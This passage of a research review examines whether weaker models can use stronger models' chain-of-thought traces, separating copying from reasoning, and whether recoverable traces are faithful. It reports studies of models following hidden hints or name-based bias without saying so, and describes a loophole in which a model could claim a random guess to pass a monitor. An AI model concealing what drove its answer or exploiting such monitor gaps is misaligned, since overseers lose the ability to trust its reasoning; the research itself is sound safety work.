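The overall ranking stays broadly the same once the stated answers are removed, but the top model changes. Kimi-K2-Thinking drops from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT, while OpenReasoning-32B ranks first on all three tasks. Copying doesn't explain gpt-oss-120b's low rank, because the model falls to last place on MATH and GPQA without the answers. Some copying may remain, since the detector missed about a quarter of the stated answers in a hand-labelled sample from MATH.

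A further check uses traces that end in a wrong answer. Readers did 33 percentage points worse on average with these traces, but writers whose correct traces helped most also tended to be the ones whose wrong traces did the least damage. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 on MATH, 0.81 on GPQA and 0.64 on LSAT. If a high score meant only that a writer's conclusions were easy to copy, the ranking should have reversed, because the same writer's wrong traces would have misled readers the most.

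This counts against pure copying, though the comparison is flawed because each writer fails on different problems. The few MATH problems that gpt-oss-120b gets wrong are presumably very hard, while the 60% that QwQ-32B gets wrong must include many easier ones that a reader might solve despite a bad trace. Consistent with this, QwQ-32B comes first on MATH when the readers get wrong traces.

### Does the reader have to be weak?

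If strong readers fill gaps and weak ones don't, changing the reader should change the results. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B rank the writers in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.90. A somewhat larger reader, OLMo-3-7B, also agrees closely with both (0.80 to 0.96). All three are fairly small, so the stronger readers that Roytburg and colleagues tried on 151 of the MATH problems are a better test. The second column of the table shows how many more problems each reader solved unaided than the two main readers did on average.

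| Reader | Advantage when unaided (points) | Utility of lowest and highest writer (%) | Rank correlation with Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | – | 49 to 75 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.9 | 71 to 96 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.1 | 62 to 85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 63.8 | 83 to 98 | 0.74 |

The scores move in the expected direction. With Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to reason, even the least useful writer reaches 83%, and the gap between the best and worst writers shrinks from about 26 points to about 16. A test with this reader would make most traces look about equally complete. Llama-3.3-70B, however, solves far more problems by itself than Phi-3-Mini, but it ranks the writers in almost the same order and separates them almost as well.

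A weak reader therefore isn't essential for finding out which writer spells out more. It is needed to test whether a trace is good enough for a weak model, which can't be determined from a correlation between rankings. Stronger readers can also skew the comparison, as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly favoured writers built on other Qwen models.

Unaided accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how well a model can use a trace. Qwen2.5-14B's unaided accuracy was only 4.9 points higher than the weak readers', but its utility scores are more than 20 points above Phi-3-Mini's at both ends of the range. If the unaided figure is right, this reader is weak at solving the problems itself but strong at continuing someone else's solution, a difference that the label "weak" hides.

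### Can a weak checker use the trace?

Safety monitoring requires checking a solution, which is a different task from continuing one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore gave weak models a problem with a complete trace and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" if all the reasoning was correct or "no" if it contained a mistake. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors and came from problems that most of the writers failed. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted a plausible mistake into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer. The researchers then discarded edited traces that had changed too much in length, used words such as "error" or did not change the answer.

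They scored precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong traces that the checker flagged). On MATH, Phi-3-Mini tended to have higher precision on traces from writers with higher first-order utility, with a rank correlation of 0.900 for inserted errors and 0.873 for natural ones. With trace length held constant, the correlation stays high for inserted errors, at 0.836, but falls to 0.482 for natural ones.

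These correlations reflect the order of the writers and give little information about the size of the differences between them. For inserted errors, Phi-3-Mini's precision was at least 0.86 on every writer, so it rarely raised false alarms. The differences in recall on natural errors matter more in practice. Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces but only 35% of those from gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate writer in the study, and a monitor that misses about two-thirds of wrong traces is of little use.

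On LSAT, the correlation between utility and precision was 0.818 for inserted errors, and 0.727 with length held constant. Precision ranged from 0.13 on Qwen3-8B's traces to 0.93 on DeepSeek-R1's. Utility had no clear relationship with recall (−0.318). A likely explanation is that being able to follow a correct trace makes a checker less likely to flag it by mistake, but no better at finding real errors.

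On GPQA, the relationship disappears. The correlation with precision for inserted errors is 0.770 before controlling for length, but −0.091 after. For natural errors, a combined measure of precision and recall is lower for writers with higher utility (−0.709). Phi-3-Mini barely beat chance on GPQA, with a balanced accuracy of 54% to 57% (chance is 50%), compared with 79% to 87% on MATH.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. A checker can redo a multiplication using only the trace, but if the trace gives a wrong value for a physical constant, the checker has to know the right one. Writing out more steps wouldn't help. This explanation seems right, and it limits what transfer utility can predict, because a trace can lead a weak reader to the right answer on a science question without enabling that reader to notice a false statement.

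The evidence is also correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They haven't shown that raising a writer's utility would make its errors easier to catch. Ordinary training also wouldn't necessarily raise utility, since the scores from reward models, which rate a model's outputs during training, had almost no correlation with the utility of individual traces (−0.09 to 0.02).

### Partial traces on problems the reader can't solve

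A weak reader is most informative on problems it would otherwise fail, and two studies appear to disagree about what happens on those problems. Bachmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B solved new AIME problems when given a fifth of a stronger model's trace. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, which were not trained to reason, but for these two they took the text only from the tidy solution that Qwen3-235B wrote after its long working. The first fifth of such a solution probably contains much more of the essential argument than the first fifth of a trace in which the model is still exploring.

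Li and Goyal (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They tested how well 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters continue reasoning that another source started. For their "guidability" test, they used problems that the reader solves at most once in eight attempts. They started the reader's thinking with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace and let the reader continue. The stronger models were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. The five best readers failed too few mathematics problems to be included, which left ten.

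Averaged over the four prefix lengths, no reader solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were too hard for all ten readers. Li and Goyal conclude that these models can't effectively use correct guidance to get beyond their own limits.

Their results look better on the larger set, which contains every problem that a given reader could rarely solve without help. On average, the readers solved 15% of these problems with the first fifth of the trace and 39% with the first four fifths. They had solved at most 12.5% without help, so the longer prefixes clearly made a difference. Copying explains part of the gain, because a third of the 80% prefixes already contained the answer. Only 6% of the 20% prefixes did, so copying can't account for all the successes at that length, but 15% isn't far above the 12.5% that the selection rule allows.

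The two studies mostly measure different things. Bachmann and colleagues report accuracy on a whole set of AIME problems, including some that the reader already solves occasionally and can solve regularly when given a good start. Li and Goyal exclude those problems. The claims also have different standards for success. A fifth of a trace can help the reader solve some problems it had not solved and still fail to help with most of them, and Li and Goyal's own figures fit that pattern.

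The evidence still conflicts on how much a stronger model can help a weak one. Li and Goyal's evidence deserves more weight, because they used 1,507 mathematics questions and ten readers, while one year's AIME has only 30 problems. Their readers did better on coding problems, scoring 21% to 47% on the shared set. But on the larger set of coding problems, most readers given four fifths of a trace did about as well when they had to answer at once as when they could continue the reasoning.

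### A gap in the trace or a weakness in the reader

The main objection to a weak reader is that its failures are ambiguous. A trace may give the identity for the AIME problem in full and stop at 28² + 3 × 28 + 1. If the reader then gets 28² wrong, its failure shows a weakness in arithmetic rather than a gap in the explanation.

Li and Goyal observed that readers often failed to recognize a correct solution in the text, rejected it and followed a wrong path. When the smallest DeepSeek-distilled model was given 80% of the trace, the text contained the answer in 46.2% of cases, but the model solved only 43.0% of the problems. In at least some cases, then, it must have gotten the question wrong with the answer in front of it, which a missing step cannot explain.

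Their other test, which they call recoverability, shows that readers also differ in how they treat text they didn't write. It takes problems a model can solve, cuts off the model's trace and inserts the opening of a trace about a different question. The model then has to return to the original problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 models solved every time without interference, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them on the standard benchmarks, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B did so 98.4% of the time.

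The position of the interruption also mattered. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered 21% of the time when the foreign text came at the beginning and 70.5% when it came a fifth of the way in. Keeping the first paragraph of the model's own trace, where it usually restates the question, raised the recovery rate from 21% to 74.5%. Li and Goyal infer that restating the question anchors what follows. This matters for transplants that replace the reader's thinking from the first word, because the reader then never restates the question in its own words.

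Training affects this behaviour too. When Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, they recovered less well than similar models trained on other writers' traces. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points. So two readers with the same benchmark score can give different results on the same trace, because one keeps following foreign text while the other returns to the question.

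Roytburg and colleagues answer the objection by comparing writers with each other and then changing the reader. If Phi-3-Mini is bad at arithmetic, that should hurt every writer's score, so the ranking of writers should still reflect their traces. The ranking also mostly holds with readers of other sizes and families, which it shouldn't if it came from a peculiarity of one reader. They accept the objection for science questions, attributing the checkers' failure on GPQA to small models' lack of knowledge.

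This is a good defence of the rankings, provided that the writers are compared on the same problems. It doesn't help interpret a single failure, or a low score on its own. That may not matter for monitoring, because a trace the monitor can't use is a problem whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. The writer should spell out more if steps are missing, whereas a reader that lacks a skill needs to be replaced with a better one. One way to tell these causes apart would be to add the suspected missing step to the trace and run the same reader again. Roytburg and colleagues edited traces only to insert mistakes, so their results don't show how often adding a step would have let the reader recover the answer.

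## The case that recoverable reasoning can still be unfaithful

A transplant test measures only the reader's behaviour, after the writer has already produced a trace and an answer. Suppose two writers produce the same trace, word for word, but one worked the problem out in those steps while the other settled on the answer at once and then composed a plausible argument for it. Every reader will respond to both traces in the same way because the text is identical, so the experimenter cannot use even a high reader score to distinguish the two writers.

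The difference between the two writers is one of faithfulness. On the definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) adopts, a faithful trace "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the conclusion.
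- Causal dependence: the conclusion really rests on the stated steps, and not on an ulterior factor.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause of the conclusion.
- Soundness: the steps are valid reasoning. Barez and colleagues relax this one, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

Transplanting a chain of thought into another model can test something like causal relevance and causal dependence, but only in the model that reads the chain. The reader's conclusion may depend on the steps even if the writer's did not. Pal and colleagues accordingly describe transfer between models as related to faithfulness but different from it.

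### Four combinations

Recoverability depends on the chain of thought and the model reading it, while faithfulness depends on the chain of thought and the model that wrote it. A chain of thought can therefore have either property without the other. In the triangle examples below, the task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The other examples are multiple-choice questions.

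| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | The model works out that the third side is 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. It needed those steps. | The prompt suggests option B. The model argues well for B without mentioning the suggestion, but would otherwise have chosen C. |
| Not recoverable | The model writes that it has no idea and will pick an option at random, then answers C. | The model writes that the third side is 16, but still answers 30. |

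In the last example, a reader that follows the steps literally gets 33, so the writer must have used a calculation it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. A strong reader might also correct the 16 and answer 30, which would make the trace recoverable but no more faithful.

The random guess is an extreme case of an honest trace that doesn't determine the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports milder cases, in which the model gives no false reason for its action, but nobody could predict the action from its reasoning.

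Models also produce unfaithful traces that look recoverable when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a superficially coherent argument each time. At least one of those answers must have come from something other than the comparison. A reader that receives only one of the arguments has little reason to reject it, since the contradiction is visible only when the two are compared.

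### Transplanting a trace without its hint

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) directly tested the case in which reasoning is recoverable but unfaithful. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts included a hint that favoured a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. The researchers kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the share of answers matching it by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked by hand one trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

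They then cut each trace after its first sentence, after its second, and so on to the end. They placed each prefix in the same model's thinking section, with the same question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. Because the model that continues the trace has the same weights as the one that wrote it, any effect of the hint on the continuations has to come through the transplanted text.

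The model gave the hinted answer more often as the prefix got longer, and the share usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a rerun that found a similar effect in two smaller models, reports results on 28 of the original problems. The 14-billion-parameter model chose the hinted answer 30% of the time with no transplanted text and 99% of the time with the whole trace. The last few percentage points may come from copying, since a whole trace usually states its conclusion, but copying wouldn't explain a gradual rise that begins with the early sentences.

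Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the model does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases many small decisions along the way, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. These models often begin to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

The experiment shows that such traces exist, but not that they are common. The researchers chose problems on which the hint worked, and they cite earlier work in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the model's answer. The hint also may not have caused the answer in all 40 traces. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 30 of 100 runs without the hint and in 41 of 100 with it, which is just enough to qualify. If the hint never turned a run away from that answer, about 30 of those 41 runs would have given it anyway, so the hint probably didn't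 change the answer in a trace picked from the 41. This problem is smaller where the hint had a large effect. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would help show whether the hint leaves any mark that a reader responds to.

### How a trace passes on a cause it omits

Suppose a question has two tempting options, A and B, with three good considerations for each. Without a hint, a model might write down two for each option and choose either. With a hint towards B, it writes down all three for B and only one for A, and doesn't go back to check. Each sentence is true, and anyone who weighs only this text will choose B. Another model can therefore recover the answer from the chain of thought, even though the text leaves out the hint that influenced which considerations were included.

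A hint can also act on the answer directly, whatever the trace contains. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately. Let *p*(*q*, *t*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question *q* after trace *t*. Let *q*′ be the question with the hint added, and *t*′ the trace the model writes when it sees *q*′. Then, averaged over questions:

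- Direct effect = *p*(*q*′, *t*) − *p*(*q*, *t*)
- Indirect effect = *p*(*q*, *t*′) − *p*(*q*, *t*)

The indirect effect is measured by transplanting the trace written under the hint into a prompt whose question lacks the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used traces that don't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when a data tag in the prompt gave the answer outright, and generally smaller when black squares marked the suggested option.

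What a transplant can detect depends on whether the hint affects the answer directly or through the text of the reasoning. If the hint acts directly, the trace may not lead another model to the hinted answer, and that failure would suggest that the trace omits something. For example, when a data tag gave Qwen3-32B the answer, the traces it wrote made the hinted answer less likely. If the hint acts through the text, the transplant succeeds and doesn't reveal the omission. A high score therefore rules out some unfaithful traces, but not those in which the hidden cause shaped the argument.

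Macar and colleagues also studied a bias that nobody had planted. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on each résumé. They generated 500 traces for each combination of name and résumé, grouped similar sentences, and measured how each group shifted the decision. Calling a candidate overqualified, for instance, shifted it strongly towards "no". The mix of sentences differed between stereotypically Black female and white male names. Averaged over eight résumés, this difference accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight. The percentage comes from a regression, so it is weaker causal evidence than the transplants, but the experiment shows a realistic version of the problem. A reader can easily follow an argument that a candidate is overqualified,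 but can't tell from it that the model would have been less likely to make that argument under another name.

### How often models mention the hints they used

The best-known figures come from Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

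Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied a good deal with the kind of hint. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

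| Hint | Content | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 |
| Metadata | A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9 |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4 |

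DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The choice of judge matters. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median trace of OLMo-3-7B-Think was 3,818 tokens. If the main judge had the same limit, it would have missed any acknowledgment that came late in a long trace.

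It is also easier to find a mention of a hint than an admission that the model relied on it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in neither the trace nor the final message. So the newer figures don't support a single rate of unfaithfulness for reasoning models, but they do show that models from many developers still follow hints without mentioning them, and that hints based on social pressure go unmentioned more often than hints that involve breaking rules.

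Zaman and Srivastava object to calling these traces unfaithful. A trace compresses a computation spread over an entire network into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. They argue that a trace that omits the hint may only be incomplete, and point out that it can still contain enough for an observer to reproduce the answer. They also sampled each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For data tags and black squares, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

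This shows that some models can mention a hint that they usually leave out, but that is less reassuring to a reader who has only one trace. The measurement is also unreliable. The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36%, so most of the mentions it reported were false alarms. The score magnifies such errors because it needs only one success in 16 tries. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as a condition of faithfulness and Zaman and Srivastava treat it as separate. Under either definition, a reader can recover the answer from a trace without learning about the hint.

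### Text that may help only its writer

The opposite mismatch would be a trace that looks useless to outsiders but helps the model that wrote it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes two ways this could happen. The extra tokens may give the model more computation before it has to answer, whatever the words are. Or some detail of phrasing or punctuation may improve the model's predictions in a way that people can't understand. In either case, a different model given the trace could fail to recover the answer, even though the trace helped the original model.

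Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) seemed to find striking examples. Jose ran DeepSeek-R1 three times on each of 100 GPQA questions, with the answer options removed, and had GPT-4o score the traces for illegibility. The average score was 4.3. At least a fifth of the traces scored 7 or more, and many of those were gibberish.

In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting the model had caused this. Jose's requests had all gone to a host called Targon, so nostalgebraist ran the same code with another host, Novita. Average illegibility fell to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, Targon got 78% wrong and Novita got 48% wrong. Targon was most likely running a damaged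 version of the model. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with the original.

In a comment on the post, Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. But Jose pointed out that illegible text might help a model even if legible text would help it more. In an earlier check with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, Jose had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correct answers. In reply, nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun compares illegible reasoning only with better reasoning. The rerun doesn't show what would happen if the model stopped when the gibberish began, although nostalgebraist suspects this would do little harm.

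Researchers could test that by forcing an answer just before the illegible stretch and again after it. If the stretch improves the answers of the model that wrote it but not those of other models that read it, the text has a use that answer recoverability can't measure. Until someone shows this in a properly hosted model, the R1 traces are poor evidence that it happens.

### When sufficient text is enough for a monitor

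People who monitor AI systems can reply that they don't need a faithful trace. If a model writes out a plan to deceive a user in its trace, a monitor can catch it, whether or not the text matches the model's internal computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into two scores from 0 to 4, which a language model assigns after reading the trace. Legibility is whether the user who asked the question could read and follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that this user would need to reach the model's final output. They distinguish both from faithfulness, which they say nobody can measure directly.

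Coverage is close to answer recoverability, but a judge estimates coverage, whereas a transplant has a reader try to get the answer from the trace. Some of the examples in the judge's instructions, about a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a hypotenuse of 5, show how the measures differ. A trace containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 2 out of 4 for coverage, although any reader could get the answer from it. In another trace, the model derives 5 correctly, then wrongly changes it to 2.92, but still gives 5 as its final answer. This trace gets full marks because the necessary reasoning is there, but a reader that had to answer immediately after it might well say 2.92. A complete solution in German to a question in English scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, and a model that reads German could easily use it.

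Emmons and colleagues scored five reasoning models on difficult problems that the models had solved. Average legibility was between 97% and 100% of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes between the models. gpt-oss-120b got 96.7% for coverage, although its traces were among the least useful to Roytburg and colleagues' weak readers.

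The argument depends on the restriction to difficult problems. If a model can't solve a task without writing out intermediate steps, the steps it needs should appear in the trace. On an easy task, it can do the work internally, and the trace may play no part in reaching the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) supports this distinction with tests on 11 models. All of them sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, though the rate varied about tenfold between models. With complex hints, which a model must work out before it can use them, the rate of silent following was rarely much above the no-hint baseline. Qwen3.5-122B was the clear exception, at 17 percentage points above it.

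Recoverable reasoning is enough when the monitor is looking for something the model has to reason about explicitly, such as a plan with several steps, and the model isn't trying to hide it. Emmons and colleagues state that their scores don't test models that deliberately evade a monitor. They also describe a loophole in their scoring rules. A chain of thought that openly declares a random guess on a multiple-choice question gets full marks for coverage, so a model could solve the problem internally, claim to have guessed, and still get full marks.

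A trace that is sufficient to recover the answer is not enough to establish why the model reached it. Many people use traces for this purpose. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and it classified 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on the trace to explain what the model was actually doing. In the hiring example, any reader of the trace could confirm that the decision follows from the stated reasons. To find the effect of the name, a monitor would have to change the name and run the original model again.

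## Whether the reader follows the reasoning, copies the answer or already knew it

A reader that gives the same answer as the writer may have reached it in three ways. It may have followed the reasoning, using steps in the trace to work the answer out. It may have copied the answer from a sentence that states it. Or it may have already known the answer, meaning that it would have solved the problem, recalled the solution or guessed correctly without the trace.

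The three kinds of reader are easy to tell apart when the writer makes a mistake. Suppose the trace for the pencil problem reads "Four packs of six make 26 pencils. She gives away 5, so subtract 5 from 26. That leaves 21." A reader that follows the reasoning can subtract 5 itself and reach 21 after the first sentence, while one that copies can't answer 21 until it sees the last sentence. A reader that relies on its own ability answers 19 however much of the trace it gets. If the trace is correct, all three end on 19, and they differ only in how much of the trace they need before they first get it right.

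| Process | Accuracy with no prefix | Before the trace states the answer | Once it does | Comparing readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Low | Rises as useful steps appear, and sooner if the reader may continue reasoning | Changes little | Better reasoners succeed from shorter prefixes |
| Copying | Low | Stays low | Jumps | Readers succeed at the same point |
| Already knowing | Already high | Stays flat | Stays flat | Readers differ from the start |

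Averaging over many questions can hide these patterns. If readers only copy the answer, but some traces state it after 30% of the text and others after 80%, average accuracy rises gradually, as it might if readers were following the reasoning. The experimenter therefore has to find where each trace first states the answer.

### Finding where the trace states the answer

Cheng and colleagues did this for all 12 pairings of their three writers and four readers. When given whole traces, the readers had come close to the writers' accuracy on all three benchmarks. To explain this, they recorded answer leakage, which they define as the first of the ten prefixes to state the correct final answer explicitly.

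AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a script can search the trace for the correct standalone number. On the other two benchmarks, a DeepSeek model judged where the complete answer first appeared in one continuous statement. The researchers instructed it not to solve the problem and not to count hints or "partial narrowing". They checked 50 of its judgments on each benchmark by hand and agreed with all of them.

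Both methods are biased. The number search can match the answer by accident, because a trace may mention 12 as a side length long before it concludes that the answer is 12. The search then marks the answer as leaked too early, which makes copying look more common than it is. The judge's strict rule has the opposite bias, because it treats a trace that has ruled out nine of ten options as not having stated the answer.

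Removing the last line of a trace is a poor safeguard against copying, because the answer can leak well before then. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) took trial answers from five reasoning models at each step and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. The timing also depends on how the model writing the trace learned to reason. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on other models' traces solved MATH problems. They stated the correct answer in the first fifth of their reasoning about 36% of the time if the training traces came from a model that could not see the answer, and 45% to 49% of the time if it could.

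### Forced answers

On AIME, forced answers follow the pattern expected from copying. Cheng and colleagues found that when the writer was right and the reader was right from at least one prefix, the reader's first correct answer came at or after leakage in 94.5% of cases. The readers' accuracy curves also nearly overlapped, although one reader solves 16% of the AIME problems with its own reasoning and another solves 46%.

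The timing alone doesn't prove that the readers copied the answer. A writer usually states an answer just after the step that produces it, and with only ten segments, the step and the answer tend to fall in the same one. A reader that carried out the last step would then first succeed at the same cut as one that copied the result.

On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. The readers' scores already differed with no prefix, and their ranking stayed roughly the same until the scores converged near the end. This pattern would be expected if the readers were using prior knowledge, which Cheng and colleagues say plays a large role on this benchmark.

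Scoring a reader by the first prefix at which it answers correctly exaggerates early success on a multiple-choice test, because every prefix gives the reader another chance to guess. A reader that picked at random among ten options at each of five prefixes would be right at least once 41% of the time. Real readers tend to repeat their previous answer, so the effect must be smaller for them, but the score doesn't require a reader to stay correct after its first success.

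On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of readers' first correct answers came before the complete solution appeared in the trace. But a trace fills in the grid of houses and attributes piece by piece, so Cheng and colleagues also counted the individual entries stated so far. Readers had seen 82.8% of the entries on average when they first succeeded. That is close to copying, because the last entries often follow by elimination. If a trace has placed four of five residents, the fifth can only go in the remaining house, so stating 80% of the grid can determine the rest.

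The average probably combines two quite different groups. If readers saw every entry in the 59.9% of cases where the complete solution had appeared, they must have seen only about 57% of entries, on average, in the rest. Elimination would rarely fill in the other 43% or so. Some puzzles in this second group may be easy enough for the reader to solve with little help, and in others the reader may have inferred several entries without writing anything down.

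Failure on a short prefix is also hard to interpret. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that models made to answer from incomplete reasoning can do worse than models given no reasoning, and suggests that this happens because the cut leaves premises and variables unresolved. A reader may therefore fail because of the cut, even when the prefix contains useful steps.

### Copying or completing the last step

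An experimenter can separate copying from completing the last step by editing the trace. Liu (*The Readout Shortcut*, 2026) did this with three small models on GSM8K school arithmetic problems that each model had solved. Each model read an edited version of its own trace and had to answer at once. This is not a transplant between models, but it shows how small models use a text that they can't continue. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The sets of problems differ slightly between conditions.

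| Text before the forced answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| All numbers wrong | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, cut before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Wrong steps, correct answer | 100.0 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Unedited trace | 100.0 | 99.6 | 60.4 |

Corrupting the steps made almost no difference as long as the right answer remained in the text. Replacing only the answer brought accuracy down to about the level of a trace in which every number was wrong, and Qwen and Llama gave the planted number more than 90% of the time. (Gemma's low score on unedited traces reflects trouble with the input format.)

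But the models could make some use of the steps. When Liu cut the trace before the answer, Qwen got 39.9% right, compared with 10.6% without a trace. About three-quarters of the problems recovered this way needed only one more arithmetic operation. The models could sometimes follow the reasoning for one step, but rarely did when there was a number to copy.

The wording around a number also affects how often the reader copies it. Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time when it came in the phrase "the answer is", 45% of the time when it stood alone and 21% of the time after the word "Note". The script Cheng and colleagues use to measure leakage on AIME treats a number that appears as a side length the same as that number in a conclusion, although a reader is much less likely to copy the side length.

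Liu's result may not apply to larger readers. In the same study, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied a new wrong number no more than about 30% of the time. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models, especially larger ones, sometimes give the right answer after a corrupted trace. They still did so when the researchers removed the question, so they probably found and repaired the error using the trace rather than ignoring it and solving the problem again.

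So copying is a particular risk with weak readers. Roytburg and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, one of Liu's three models, as one of their two main readers for scoring traces. But their ranking of writers stayed broadly the same when they counted only the text before any stated answer.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, tested much larger models on 158 questions from RoR-Bench, a set of familiar-looking problems with small changes that make the usual answer wrong. Prior knowledge is a handicap here, because a model that recalls the standard solution gets the question wrong. Five of the models they tested expose their reasoning, and these averaged:

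- 28.6% with the question alone
- 46.5% with a trace from which the researchers had removed every sentence that revealed the answer
- 57.8% with a trace in which a placeholder replaced the answer
- 77.0% with the full trace

These figures seem too weak to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models depend mainly on the stated answer. The full trace raised accuracy by 48.4 points. Masking the answer left 60% of that gain, and removing the answer sentences still left 37%. The models had also written the traces after being told the answer, so they may have written less of a derivation than usual. However, masking leaves hints in place, so part of the 60% comes from answers that the model inferred from the text around the placeholder.

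### Success before the answer appears

Letting readers continue reasoning before they answer (free continuation) changes the result on AIME. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the trace first states the answer 70% of the way through. Readers that had to answer immediately succeeded only from that point on, and most began to succeed at the same point. Several readers that could continue reasoning succeeded earlier, at different points. Over all AIME cases, 88.11% of first correct answers under free continuation came before the trace stated the answer, so those readers can't have copied it from the trace.

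The readers may have been able to solve some of the problems without a prefix. Cheng and colleagues don't state whether the 88.11% leaves out such problems. A separate analysis left them out and found 494 cases in which a reader failed without a prefix but succeeded with one that didn't yet contain the answer. The writers' accuracy on the 90 AIME problems implies that the writer was right in 832 combinations of problem, writer and reader. So if the 494 are all the cases of this kind, the trace helped a reader solve a problem it had otherwise failed, before revealing the answer, in at most 59% of those combinations.

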